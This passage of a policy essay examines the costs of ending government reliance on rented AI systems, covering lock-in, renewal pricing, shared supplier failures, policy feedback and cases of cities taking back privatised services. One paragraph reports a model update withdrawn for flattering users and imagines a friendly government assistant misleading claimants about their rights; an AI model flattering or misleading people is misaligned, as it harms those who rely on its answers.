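| Security approval | £10m | £3m | It gets a second supplier approved in advance. |
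| Contract penalties | £20m | £2m | It negotiates a break clause. |
| **Total** | **£120m** | **£30m** | |

The ministry may have to pay to move its own records. Cloud providers charge "egress fees" for transferring data out, and the CMA found that these affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data most. Some of the ministry's work may also be useless with another provider. For example, staff may have spent years refining instructions for one model, and another model may respond to them differently. Connections are also a problem, because providers' features and interfaces differ too much for customers to swap one service for another.

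Staff habits can tie an office to a product even when it is technically easy to replace. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, said she "would weep" if she had to destroy her account with the chatbot Claude, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The article also cites a survey in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If staff dislike a replacement, some may keep using the old system without permission.

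Revalidation means checking that the new system decides claims properly. The old system's results are not evidence of this. Revalidation can take longer than moving the data, because the comparison with caseworkers described earlier can take more than six months.

Security approval limits which suppliers a government can move to. American agencies may use only cloud providers that have authorisation from FedRAMP, a federal security programme, or are in the process of getting it. The news organisation ProPublica found that one Microsoft cloud product took five years to get authorisation. A government that needs to switch quickly therefore has to choose among suppliers that already have approval.

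### Cheap entry and expensive renewal

Switching costs give a supplier power over its existing customers, so suppliers compete hard for new ones. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics, describes how firms do this with introductory offers and price wars.

Suppose the ministry needs a system for two years. Running it costs any supplier £20 million a year, and switching suppliers would cost the ministry £15 million. In the second year, the supplier can charge just under £35 million before the ministry would do better to leave. Rival suppliers foresee this profit, so they compete for the contract by offering the first year for £5 million. The ministry pays £40 million in total, which is what the two years cost to provide.

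On these assumptions the buyer loses nothing, and Farrell and Klemperer accept that such competition can adequately replace ordinary competition. But this depends on the buyer foreseeing its switching costs. If switching turns out to cost £30 million, the supplier can charge £50 million in the second year, and the ministry pays £55 million in all. The supplier can also let support get slower or add restrictions. A contract can fix the renewal price in advance, but it can't easily specify every way the service might get worse.

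The government that enjoys the discount may also have left office by the time the higher bills arrive. Even if the discount offsets the later increase, the country has traded away some of its power to leave the provider, which later voters may need.

### The $1 offers to American agencies

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic then offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for such offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

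Ask Sage, a competing software company, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. Its chief executive argued that the deals would lead to lock-in and broke pricing and competition rules, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Tillipman warned that agencies' leverage would "not survive renewal". In August 2026, a month before the three offers were due to expire, the government had not said publicly what would replace them.

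Agencies now pay much more, but on better terms than these warnings implied. OpenAI's new agreement runs for 27 months from October 2026 and gives agencies half off their usage, with no access fee or minimum spend (GSA, 2026). The price list in GSA's *Buy SI*, updated in November, shows a 40% discount on Claude until January 2029 and Gemini still at 47 cents until February 2027. If an agency's 10,000 employees each used $20 of ChatGPT a month at list price, its annual bill after the discount would be $1.2 million, up from $1. But the agency could stop using ChatGPT without paying a penalty, and several rivals are on the same list.

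The offers therefore fit the first half of the theory, in which a supplier starts with low prices and then raises them, better than the second half, in which it exploits customers who cannot leave. Agencies mostly bought general-purpose assistants, which need few connections to other systems, and several suppliers were competing for the renewals. It is too early to rule out the second half, because the new prices took effect only in October. A percentage discount also doesn't cap the bill if the supplier can raise its list price.

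After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft gave the US government free security upgrades for a limited time. ProPublica found that switching to a competitor afterwards would have been so cumbersome and costly that agencies had little choice but to pay for the more expensive subscriptions. A former salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent government request. Security software affects nearly everything an agency does, and an AI system that decides benefit claims would be more like that software than like a chatbot.

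Discounts can also help customers leave a provider. The US Department of Transportation is moving its staff to Google's office software under a five-year, $89 million contract. Company executives say a OneGov discount made the contract possible. The first users switched in about 22 days, and 50,000 more are due to follow, according to FedScoop. A government should accept some discounts, but it should first find out what leaving the new provider would cost.

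### When leaving pays

The earlier calculation of how much misconduct voters would tolerate used a single exit cost, C. It is more useful to split this into S, the one-off cost of moving, and D, the loss during the transition, such as late payments and the expense of running two systems at once. If staying loses h a year compared with the alternative, and T years remain, leaving pays when

h × T > S + D

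The yearly loss a government will tolerate is therefore (S + D) / T. If the unprepared ministry has S = £120 million, D = £60 million and T = 6, it will tolerate a loss of £30 million a year. If preparation cuts S to £30 million and D to £15 million, it will tolerate only £7.5 million a year.

T should be the number of years for which the ministry expects to need the service, even if the current contract ends sooner, because a bad system will keep doing harm if the contract is renewed. A minister who thinks only about an election two years away will use T = 2 and tolerate a loss of £90 million a year. With T = 6, the tolerated annual loss is £30 million, but it rises to £37.5 million if there is a 20% chance that the replacement will be no better than the old system.

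Preparing to switch protects the ministry even if it never leaves, because it reduces what the supplier can extract by up to £22.5 million a year. If preparation costs £5 million a year, or £30 million over six years, the £135 million it would save in a move alone justifies the expense when the chance of moving is above 22%. Its effect on the supplier's behaviour justifies it at lower odds too.

The loss h includes harm to claimants as well as money, and a ministry that has stopped comparing the system with caseworkers will struggle to estimate it. Even with a correct estimate, the government may not act, because people who benefit from the system may resist its removal.

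### Suppliers that fail together

Having several suppliers protects a government only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two AI systems are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each system's failures come from a shared cloud provider, both are down together for about 44 hours a year.

This kind of overlap is likely. In the UK and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and Amazon each have 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, and the CMA found that many smaller software companies rely on that infrastructure to provide their own services. AI companies also depend on a small number of chip makers, so a chip shortage could stop several of them at once from expanding.

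Models can share errors as well as outages. Their developers train them on much of the same internet text, often with similar methods, and some train new models on the outputs of older ones.

A ministry can check whether two systems make the same mistakes by running both on 5,000 past claims. If each gets 10% wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they should share about 50 of their 500 errors. If they share 300, the second system would correct only 200 of the first one's errors and add 200 of its own.

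It also helps to record what each supplier depends on. Suppose suppliers A and B rent the same cloud, while A and C build on the same model. The ministry has three contracts, but an outage at the cloud provider would stop A's and B's systems, and a flaw in the shared model would affect A's and C's. Only B and C share neither a cloud nor a model.

### What a supplier can do to its customer

When a government rents an AI system, the supplier usually keeps control of the computers that run it. The supplier can replace the model with one that decides some claims differently, or tighten its safeguards so that the system no longer answers questions about, say, a claimant's mental illness. It can also retire the model or stop serving that country, by choice or because its own government orders it to.

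A contract may not prevent dependence on a provider. Tillipman (2026) examined an agreement that lets the US government put OpenAI's models to "any lawful use". She points out that OpenAI still controls the cloud and the safeguards, and that this control could restrict the government more in practice than the written limits Anthropic had asked for. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon has limited control over its AI systems partly because it mostly rents them.

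The supplier may therefore be better able to end the arrangement than the government is. Suppose the ministry pays £40 million a year to a company with annual revenue of £40 billion. If they part, the company loses 0.1% of its revenue, while the unprepared ministry loses £180 million. Officials may take this into account when they consider a complaint or a fine, even if the company makes no threat.

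In Pettit's terms, the citizens' control then depends partly on the supplier's goodwill. Companies may rarely abandon paying customers, but a ministry that rents AI has less protection than it has with its electricity supplier. Regulators usually require electricity companies to keep supplying, and one company's electricity works the same as another's. An AI contract can provide some similar protection by fixing the model version and requiring notice of any change. The notice has to be longer than the time needed to move. If moving takes 18 months, 90 days' notice leaves the ministry without a service for about 15 months.

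### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest in giving cloud customers a right to switch providers. Under its Data Act, providers can require no more than two months' notice, and customers must typically be able to complete the move within 30 days, according to the news site PYMNTS. Providers may charge no more than their actual costs for switching until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. They may still charge "proportionate" early termination fees, though the Act gives little guidance on what that means, according to the law firm RPC's *The EU Data Act is live*.

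In July 2026, EU governments were still negotiating amendments that would confirm providers' right to these fees and exempt some older contracts from most switching duties. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that the amendments do not settle whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only have its data moved. It is also unclear how far the Act covers software that companies provide over the internet, which could include many AI systems. Of the costs in the ministry's table, the Act would reduce those of moving data and perhaps the contract penalties, but not those of retraining staff or revalidation.

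The UK has identified the problem but has not yet imposed a remedy. In 2025 the CMA's inquiry recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The CMA's board decided not to prioritise the investigations, partly because both companies had taken steps to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with others (Macfarlanes, *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). In October 2026 the CMA said that more could be done, and in November it asked for further evidence (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It has also proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

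American guidance relies on the agencies that buy AI to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. In April 2025, the White House budget office published *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which told agencies to consider data portability and long-term interoperability to avoid this costly dependence. It recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer, the portability of data and models, and transparent pricing, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Four months later, the government began signing the $1 deals, with few public details of what agencies would pay at renewal. An almost free first year makes it easy for agencies to neglect advice to plan for the whole life of a contract.

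These rules should have little direct effect on how well AI systems perform, but providers might offer smaller discounts if they can no longer count on customers staying.

### Keeping an alternative ready

A government can do more for itself, but the technical remedies often mean accepting a less capable system for some of the work.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
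| Open standards for data and connections | High costs of moving records and rebuilding links | The ministry may have to do without features that only one supplier offers. |
| A second supplier that handles some claims | A sudden failure or withdrawal by the first | Some claimants get the less accurate system. |
| Open-weight models | A supplier that changes or ends its service | The best ones usually trail the best closed models by some months. |
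| A publicly run model | Dependence on private suppliers | A model trained on a public budget would probably trail further. |

Open standards are agreed formats that any supplier can use. Using them for records costs little, so a ministry has little reason not to insist on them. Using them to govern how the ministry works with the model can reduce accuracy, because they may rule out features that only one supplier offers. If such a feature would raise accuracy by one percentage point, giving it up would cause 120 extra wrong decisions a month among 12,000 claims.

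If a second supplier is less accurate, giving it only a small share of the work limits the harm to claimants. Suppose it decides 10% of the 12,000 monthly claims and its error rate is two percentage points higher than the main supplier's. That adds 24 wrong decisions a month, some of which reviewers can correct. In return, the ministry has a second system with working connections, security approval and a record on real claims.

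Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A ministry that runs its own copy can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, and nobody can withdraw it remotely. But the ministry needs computers and a technical team, and has to fix security problems itself. If it rents the computers from the same cloud provider that its main AI supplier uses, one outage can still stop both the supplier's service and the ministry's own copy.

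Open models lag the best closed ones by some months, but deciding housing benefit claims doesn't necessarily require the newest model. If last year's best closed model was accurate enough, an open one may be accurate enough now. The lag matters more for work such as defending networks against attackers who use the latest AI. A ministry should compare open and closed models on its own cases, because general benchmarks may not reflect the difference there.

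A publicly run model could be one the state trains itself or an open-weight model it hosts. Hosting is much cheaper and sacrifices less performance. Either way, the ministry may come to depend on the public agency that runs the model, and ministers may find it harder to close an agency than to cancel a contract. The ministry would still need exportable records and a second system.

For housing benefit, the ministry could reasonably have a closed model decide most claims and an open-weight model, running on a different cloud, decide a tenth of them. If the two proved equally accurate, the ministry could give the open model most of the claims and keep the closed one as the alternative.

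## How beneficiaries and habits make a delegation hard to end

A ministry may keep a bad system even when it has a replacement ready and enough money to switch, because people who benefit from it or are used to it resist the change. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy in force changes the politics that decide whether it survives.

### How a policy creates its own defenders

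The best-known account is the political scientist Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), which describes how government programmes create "spoils" that give people a reason to organise. After Congress first made their pensions more generous, for example, American veterans of the Civil War organised and demanded more. A programme can also help a group to recruit. Swedish trade unions ran the country's unemployment funds, which gave workers a good reason to join a union.

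Policies also become hard to reverse when people make commitments that depend on them, even if nobody organises. In the United States, today's workers pay for today's pensions. If the government replaced this system with private savings, one generation would have to pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own. Pierson argues that this put privatisation out of reach for President Reagan. Britain's earnings-related pension scheme was much less mature, and Margaret Thatcher's government was able to shift provision towards private pensions.

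An AI system that decides housing benefit claims could lead to similar commitments. Landlords might accept more tenants on benefits because the system pays within three days, and charities might write software that reads its decisions. Both would be worse off if the system were withdrawn, whether or not they cared about AI.

Pierson (2000) also explains why timing matters in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. In a process with increasing returns, each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first four draws are red, the urn holds five red balls and one black, and the red share will on average settle at 83%. If four red draws come when the urn already holds 50 balls of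 each colour, that average is only 52%.

A delegation is therefore easiest to reverse in its first year or two, when there is the least evidence about how well it works. The urn exaggerates the problem, because a parliament can repeal a law but nobody can take balls out of the urn. But politicians have little reason to repeal a law if the drawbacks come before the next election and the benefits after it. When an adviser raised the long-term finances of the state pension system, Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem".

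### Which reforms last

*The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* points out that many policies never acquire strong defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that an American spending programme has a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about 90% of programmes would survive the decade, though the risk rises when the party balance in Congress changes.

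Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last when they destroy the arrangements they replace. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected established airlines from competition for decades. Once the board closed, those airlines had no regulator through which to restore the old policy. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, removed many tax breaks without changing how Congress writes tax law. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, according to Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform*.

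To make a reform last, Patashnik advises dismantling the arrangements it replaces. A parliament that wants to be able to end an AI delegation should instead keep the caseworkers and offices that the system could replace. If it later decides to end the delegation for good, it should follow his advice and dismantle the system's links to other government software, so that a future minister cannot easily switch it back on.

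### The failed repeal of the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, extended health insurance to millions of Americans by subsidising private insurance and expanding Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. No Republican in Congress voted for it, and by the end of 2016 the House of Representatives had voted more than 60 times to repeal all or part of it. From January 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency.

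The law did not seem to have strong defenders. In an interview for the Watson Institute's *Healthy change* (2016), Patashnik called the law's feedback effects "fairly anemic", partly because it treated groups so differently that they did not form a single constituency. He still doubted that Congress would repeal it outright.

Béland, Rocco and Waddan (2019), in *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act*, explain why the law was hard to repeal. By 2016, the number of people without insurance had fallen by about 20 million since 2010. Sixteen states with Republican governors had expanded Medicaid, and 87% of people in those states thought it important to keep the extra federal money. Some of the governors defended the expansion. Associations of doctors and hospitals opposed the House's repeal bill, under which Congress's budget office estimated that 23 million people would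 lose coverage. Republicans also struggled to offer an alternative, because the law already used ideas from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The threat of repeal also made the Affordable Care Act more popular. In June 2017, more than half of Americans viewed it favourably for the first time in the Kaiser Family Foundation's polling. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, connect this kind of reaction to people's fear of losing what they have. Even the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski acknowledged "some of the things in the ACA we actually liked", according to KFF Health News.

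In July the Senate rejected a narrow version of repeal by 51 votes to 49, with Murkowski, Susan Collins and John McCain joining the Democrats. One more Republican vote for repeal would have produced a tie, which the vice-president could have broken. Policy feedback therefore made repeal harder but did not rule it out. Twenty-one Republican senators came from states whose Republican governors had expanded Medicaid, and most of them voted with their party.

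Later that year Congress removed the tax penalty for people without insurance, which was the part of the law with the fewest defenders. In 2021 Congress introduced more generous subsidies with an end date. Millions of people used them, but they lapsed at the end of 2025. Because of the end date, their opponents did not need to pass a repeal.

### Policies that undermine their own support

Feedback can also weaken a policy. In a 2015 article summarised by Béland and colleagues, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three ways this happens. Organised groups may suffer losses they did not expect when they accepted the policy. Opponents may persuade voters to abandon it, especially if its costs are concentrated and easy to see. And as its problems grow, experts and politicians may develop more alternatives. Opponents still need a political opportunity, such as a change of government.

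Visible costs helped to end the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which gave older Americans more health cover, including for prescription drugs. Reagan insisted that older people pay for it themselves, and the richest had to pay up to $800 extra. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that opponents falsely claimed everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. People had not had time to build their lives around it, so its repeal does not show that an established programme would be as easy to end.

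A bad AI system may not undermine itself in this way. In the earlier example, a model update caused 80 extra refusals a month among 12,000 housing benefit claims. The people refused do not know one another, and everyone else notices only that payments arrive quickly. AI companies release models so often that alternatives will probably appear, but most will be other AI systems, so switching to one would not return the work to people.

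### What the law says about reliance

A reliance interest is a stake people acquire in an existing policy by arranging their lives or work around it. The US Supreme Court considered how much protection such interests deserve in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme begun in 2012 that let about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children live and work there for renewable two-year periods without fear of deportation. The Trump administration announced in 2017 that it would end the programme.

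The Court ruled by five votes to four that the administration had ended DACA unlawfully. Everyone agreed that the government had the power to end it. But under American administrative law an agency must give adequate reasons for changing a policy, and the department had not considered that people had started degrees, careers, businesses and families because of the programme. The government replied that DACA conferred no rights and lasted only two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that people's reliance on the programme might count for less because of this, but held that the department still had to consider it. The department could, for example, have considered letting people finish a degree or a course of medical treatment first, though it did not have to adopt any such measure and could have concluded that other interests mattered more.

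Justice Thomas argued in dissent that DACA had been unlawful from the start, so the department did not need to weigh anything. He also warned that the ruling would let a government bind its successors by starting a programme with a simple memorandum. The ruling delayed the change. Nearly three years passed between the announcement and the judgment, and the administration left office without ending DACA.

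If the same rule applied to an AI delegation, a ministry could end the delegation but would first have to find out who depended on it. The rule covers agencies, not Congress, so a legislature that revoked a delegation by passing a law would not have to do this.

### When reliance is a fair claim

People who have relied on a policy have a stronger claim if the government encouraged them to rely on it, if they had no reason to expect it to end, and if their commitments are hard to undo. They can usually claim time or help, but seldom the continuation of the policy. If reliance could block revocation altogether, citizens would lose a little more control over a delegation each year it lasted, and people who had arranged their affairs around it could veto everyone else's decision to end it.

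Applied to housing benefit, this distinction might work as follows:

| Who relied | What they relied on | What they can fairly ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant who signed a lease | A benefit award she had already received | Payment until the award would have ended |
| A charity that wrote software | The format of the system's decisions | Notice, and details of the new format |
| A caseworker who retrained to review AI decisions | A job the ministry had encouraged her to take | Retraining or another post |
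| A supplier that built a data centre | A renewal the contract never promised | Whatever the contract says |

The people with the best claims may have the least power to press them. In 1996 the United States abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which paid cash to poor families. Good Authority's *Obamacare is the law of the land. But it’s still vulnerable* (2017) lists this as an exception to the rule that politicians rarely dismantle social programmes. Recipients depended on the programme for basic necessities but had far less influence than hospitals or doctors. A ministry that judges reliance by how many complaints it receives would probably give too much to the supplier and too little to claimants.

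### Suppliers, spent savings and attached users

A supplier has a much stronger reason to defend a delegation than any one citizen has to oppose it. Suppose a supplier makes €10 million a year from a system, and ending it would save 20 million taxpayers €1 each. Together they would save €20 million, but no taxpayer would spend more than €1 on the campaign, while the supplier could spend millions. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Similar groups could campaign over government contracts.

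Pierson notes that groups also gain influence when governments depend on them for information and skilled staff. If only the supplier knows how the benefits system works, parliament has to ask the supplier how risky it would be to switch it off.

People who never use an AI system can come to defend a delegation to it because they benefit from the money it saves. Suppose a benefits agency saves €150 million a year by having AI decide claims, and parliament spends the money on free school meals. To return those decisions to caseworkers, a later parliament would have to raise taxes or cut something, perhaps the meals. Parents would have a reason to oppose the change even if they had no opinion about AI.

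Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a companion. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

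On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had made newer models' personalities easier to adjust. That was probably still several hundred thousand people, and they got just over two weeks' notice. But most people had moved to something else in the six months since the first attempt.

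This is a small case, involving a company and customers who could turn to competitors, but it suggests that a gradual withdrawal can succeed where a sudden one fails. It also shows why attachment is poor evidence of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and people may become attached to a model partly because it flatters them. A government assistant that claimants found friendly could be just as hard to remove, even if it often misled them about their rights.

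### Making a delegation easier to end

Notice gives people time to adjust, but it also prolongs any harm the system is causing. If a system wrongly refuses 80 extra people a month, six months' notice means 480 more wrongful refusals. The ministry can reduce this conflict by ending parts of the delegation at different times. For example, it could send refusals to caseworkers immediately but keep payment dates and data formats the same for six months so that landlords and charities can prepare.

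The law should state that a trial gives nobody a right to have the system continue. Claimants should keep any award they receive, but the supplier should have no claim to a renewal, and the ministry should not reorganise its offices around the system. Short-term arrangements can make a programme easier to end. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which the United States created in 1933 to give unemployed young people work. Congress treated it as temporary, so it never acquired a secure institutional home or a strong political base, and it ended when the Second World War created other work. After *Regents*, a statement that a trial is temporary would probably weaken reliance claims in an American court without removing them, but it will not stop people from forming habits around a trial that runs for eight years.

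Help with the transition can turn opponents into supporters, or at least make them less determined. The ministry could pay claimants an advance whenever a changeover delays a decision, and guarantee jobs to staff who review the AI's work. Patashnik finds that reformers often need such side payments, but Kamarck warns that too many can make a reform fail, and blames them in part for the failure of an American climate bill in 2008. It makes sense to reserve most of the help for people who could not have protected themselves, unlike the supplier, which could have asked for better terms when it negotiated its contract.

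Parliament can also hold back some of the savings until the first renewal vote. If the agency puts half of its €150 million a year in reserve, it will have €225 million after three years, enough to pay 4,000 caseworkers at €50,000 each for more than a year. The other half could pay for one-off expenses, such as repairs to school buildings. The drawback is that children who could have had free meals go without them for three years. A finance ministry will also be tempted to spend the reserve, so the law should require a vote in parliament to release it.

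## What happened when cities took privatised services back

City councils have ended hundreds of arrangements with private firms, including many with established suppliers, staff and routines. Returning a local service from a private operator to public management is called remunicipalisation, and it provides the largest body of evidence on how governments take back work they have delegated. It has cost anywhere from almost nothing to more than a billion euros, depending mostly on what the government still owned and how the contract ended.

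### How many decisions took effect

Albalate, Bel and Reeves (2019), in *Easier said than done*, examined 834 decisions to take services back, made in 44 countries since 2000. By 2017 governments had carried out 54% of them. Those returns took 1.25 years on average from decision to completion, and the slowest took eight. The KBS Research Bulletin (2021), from the University of Limerick's business school, gives the same total and the same 54% in its summary of the published study. The version that Albalate and his co-authors published in 2021 lists 45 countries instead of 44. The figures by type of service come from the working paper:

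| Service | Decisions carried out | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89% | 1.57 |
| Health | 76% | 0.52 |
| Education | 64% | 0.75 |
| Transport | 55% | 1.26 |
| Waste | 46% | 0.93 |
| Other local services | 45% | 0.70 |
| Water | 17% | 1.14 |

Governments carried out 53% of decisions to take a service back when its contract expired, but only 28% of decisions to terminate a contract early. This gap may be due to the sector rather than the timing, because two-thirds of the terminations were in water, where governments carried out few decisions of any kind. If they carried out 17% of water terminations, as with other water decisions, they must have carried out about half of the terminations in other services, which is close to the rate for expired contracts. The stronger reason to wait for a contract to expire is that early termination can lead to compensation and a lawsuit.

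Returns succeeded most often, at 68%, when the company itself sold its shares or withdrew. These returns took about six months on average, perhaps because the council had no choice but to act.

Albalate and colleagues also estimate that network services, which depend on pipes or cables, have about half the odds of a completed return. If another service had a 60% chance, a network service would have about 43%. Energy is a network service, yet it has the highest rate in the table. Most of the energy cases are German, and in the model German decisions have roughly seven times the odds of decisions in most other countries. After adjusting for this, network services do worse than others, largely because of water. Because so many of the German cases are in energy, the model cannot show clearly whether Germany is good at taking services back or German energy networks are unusually easy to take back.

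### What the campaigners' data can show

A coalition of trade unions and campaign groups, including the Transnational Institute (TNI), collected the 834 cases. The coalition is not neutral about privatisation, which TNI writes "has utterly failed to deliver on its promises". Campaigners have a reason to look for returns that happened and went well, and they know some countries much better than others. Their list also includes some new public services that no private firm had run.

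The 54% may also be too low. *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, by Albalate, Bel and Reeves, uses a newer database, Public Futures, which TNI runs with the University of Glasgow. It counts 1,052 local returns between 2000 and 2023, and only 18 decisions that councils had yet to carry out. Of the completed returns, 333 were in water. The older data listed 269 water decisions, only about 46 of them as complete. Councils completed about 200 returns of all kinds from 2018 to 2023, so even if all of these were in water, about 130 of the 333 must date from before 2018, nearly three times the 46 in the older data. Campaigners may have found some of the extra cases later, but others were probably complete in 2017 and simply lacked a completion date, so the 17% figure for water deserves little confidence.

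Neither database covers councils that were unhappy with a private operator but never decided to act. The data cover only the last three of the five links that a revocation needs, from finding a replacement to making the withdrawal take effect, so even a completion rate of 100% would not mean that citizens could usually get a failing service back.

### Paris, where the pipes stayed and the software left

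Paris is the best-documented case. Since 1985, a subsidiary of Veolia had distributed water on the right bank of the Seine and a subsidiary of Suez on the left, while a company that the city mostly owned produced the water. In November 2007, Mayor Bertrand Delanoë promised to put production and distribution under one public operator if re-elected. He won, and the city let the two distribution contracts expire at the end of 2009.

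Paris prepared thoroughly, spending €1.2 million on studies, comparing ten ways of organising the service, and auditing the distributors' staff and computer systems to identify possible problems. Many of these problems occurred anyway, according to *L'alimentation en eau potable à Paris* (2017) by the regional audit office, CRC Île-de-France. Parisians had water throughout, but the new operator, Eau de Paris, had internal problems for several years.

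Only 155 of Veolia's 347 employees and 73 of Suez's 165 moved to Eau de Paris, or 45% overall. Almost none of the managers moved, and neither did the support teams, because many of these people also worked on the companies' other contracts. The auditors concluded that important knowledge was lost in the transfer. Eau de Paris also took on the old production company's staff, and its workforce doubled, according to the Inspection générale's *Audit du train de vie d'Eau de Paris* (2013). Putting everyone on the same terms added 1.5% to 2.5% a year to the wage bill for a time.

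The computer systems were a bigger obstacle. Each company ran its Paris software on systems it shared with the rest of its group, and the two companies' systems were incompatible. Most customers had meters that sent readings automatically, which the city needed for billing, but these meters worked only with the systems of the company that had installed them. Eau de Paris had to sign temporary contracts, without competitive bidding, with the two firms it had just replaced. It switched to its own system in July 2011 on one bank of the Seine and in October on the other, about a year and a half after the takeover.

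The old operators did little to help. According to *L'eau à Paris* (2013), the new operator Eau de Paris' own account, they brought lawyers to working meetings in late 2008 because they still expected the city to change its mind. "They left with the keys, the lists," Eau de Paris' director said later. Two opposition councillors also asked a court to annul the decision. The court rejected all their arguments in May 2010, when the new operator was already running the service.

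The auditors put the cost of the transition at nearly €30 million, or about €13 per resident. Eau de Paris says the change saves €35 million to €40 million a year, which would have covered that cost within a year. But part of this saving comes from taxes that a public operator does not owe. The auditors value these at about €0.10 per cubic metre, which comes to €17 million a year on the 170 million cubic metres that Paris uses. This part of the saving is a transfer to water customers from the public budgets that used to receive the taxes.

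### Berlin, which had sold shares

In 1999 Berlin sold 49.9% of its water company to private investors, eventually RWE and Veolia, for about €1.7 billion. The contracts were secret and protected the investors' returns. *Here to Stay*, a report by supporters of public water, blames the arrangement for soaring bills and too little investment. In February 2011 a citizens' campaign forced a referendum on publishing the contracts, and about 666,000 people, 98% of those who took part, voted in favour.

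The vote gave Berliners information but did not return the company to them. The investors owned shares, so the city could not just wait for a contract to end. It bought RWE's half of their stake for €618 million in 2012 and Veolia's for €590 million in 2013. The total was about €350 per resident, more than 25 times what the transition cost Paris. The city borrowed the money and planned to repay it from the water company's profits over 30 years, so customers are paying for the purchase through their bills.

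Staffing, by contrast, was easy because the employees had always worked for the water company itself. They kept the same jobs, managers and computer systems when the shares changed hands. Prices fell afterwards, but in June 2012, before either purchase was complete, the federal competition authority had ordered the company to cut them by about 18%. Berlin might therefore have got much of the reduction without buying back the shares.

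### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise offenders in the community. In 2014 the British government split this work in England and Wales. A public service kept the high-risk offenders, and the rest went to 21 companies, which private firms soon took over. The companies received fewer cases than they expected and lost money. Inspectors found that some were supervising offenders by telephone.

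In July 2018 the government decided to end the contracts more than a year early. The National Audit Office calculated in 2019 that rescuing and then ending them would cost at least £467 million more than the original contracts required. Ministers still planned to hire private firms for some of the work, such as running unpaid community service, and dropped this plan only in June 2020, when the pandemic had made it look too risky.

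More than 7,000 employees moved from the companies into a single public Probation Service in June 2021, nearly three years after the first decision. The government could do this because the companies employed people to do the work, many of whom had been public probation officers before 2014. The transfer did not solve the service's problems. Inspectors continued to report heavy caseloads and a shortage of experienced officers. The shortage was partly due to years of reorganisation, which had driven many of those officers out.

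### Trains and the operator of last resort

Taking a service back can be cheap when the government has prepared for it, as it did with Britain's railways. A law passed in 2024 makes public ownership the normal outcome when a private train company's contract ends. South Western Railway returned to public ownership in May 2025, c2c in July and Greater Anglia in October. The government waited for the contracts to run out, so it owed the companies no compensation for early termination.

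The government also already had a way to run the trains itself. Since the 1990s, the law has required ministers to keep services running if a private operator fails, and they do this through a public company known as the operator of last resort. The state ran the main line from London to Edinburgh from 2009 to 2015, and took it back in 2018, because private operators had twice promised to pay more than they could afford. By the time the 2024 law passed, the public company was running four networks. It had managers who had taken over a railway before, and it could add another without inventing a procedure.

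Little changed for drivers and guards, who kept their jobs. The track was already public, and the state took over the leases on the trains, which mostly belong to private leasing companies. The government has made changing operators almost routine, though passengers may or may not get a better service.

### What happened to prices and quality

In Paris, the public operator cut the price of water by 8% in 2011. This is the most quoted result of any remunicipalisation, but it is less impressive because two neighbouring suburban water authorities kept their private operators and negotiated lower prices too.

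| Price per cubic metre | 2010 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (public from 2010) | €1.225 | €1.193 | −2.6% |
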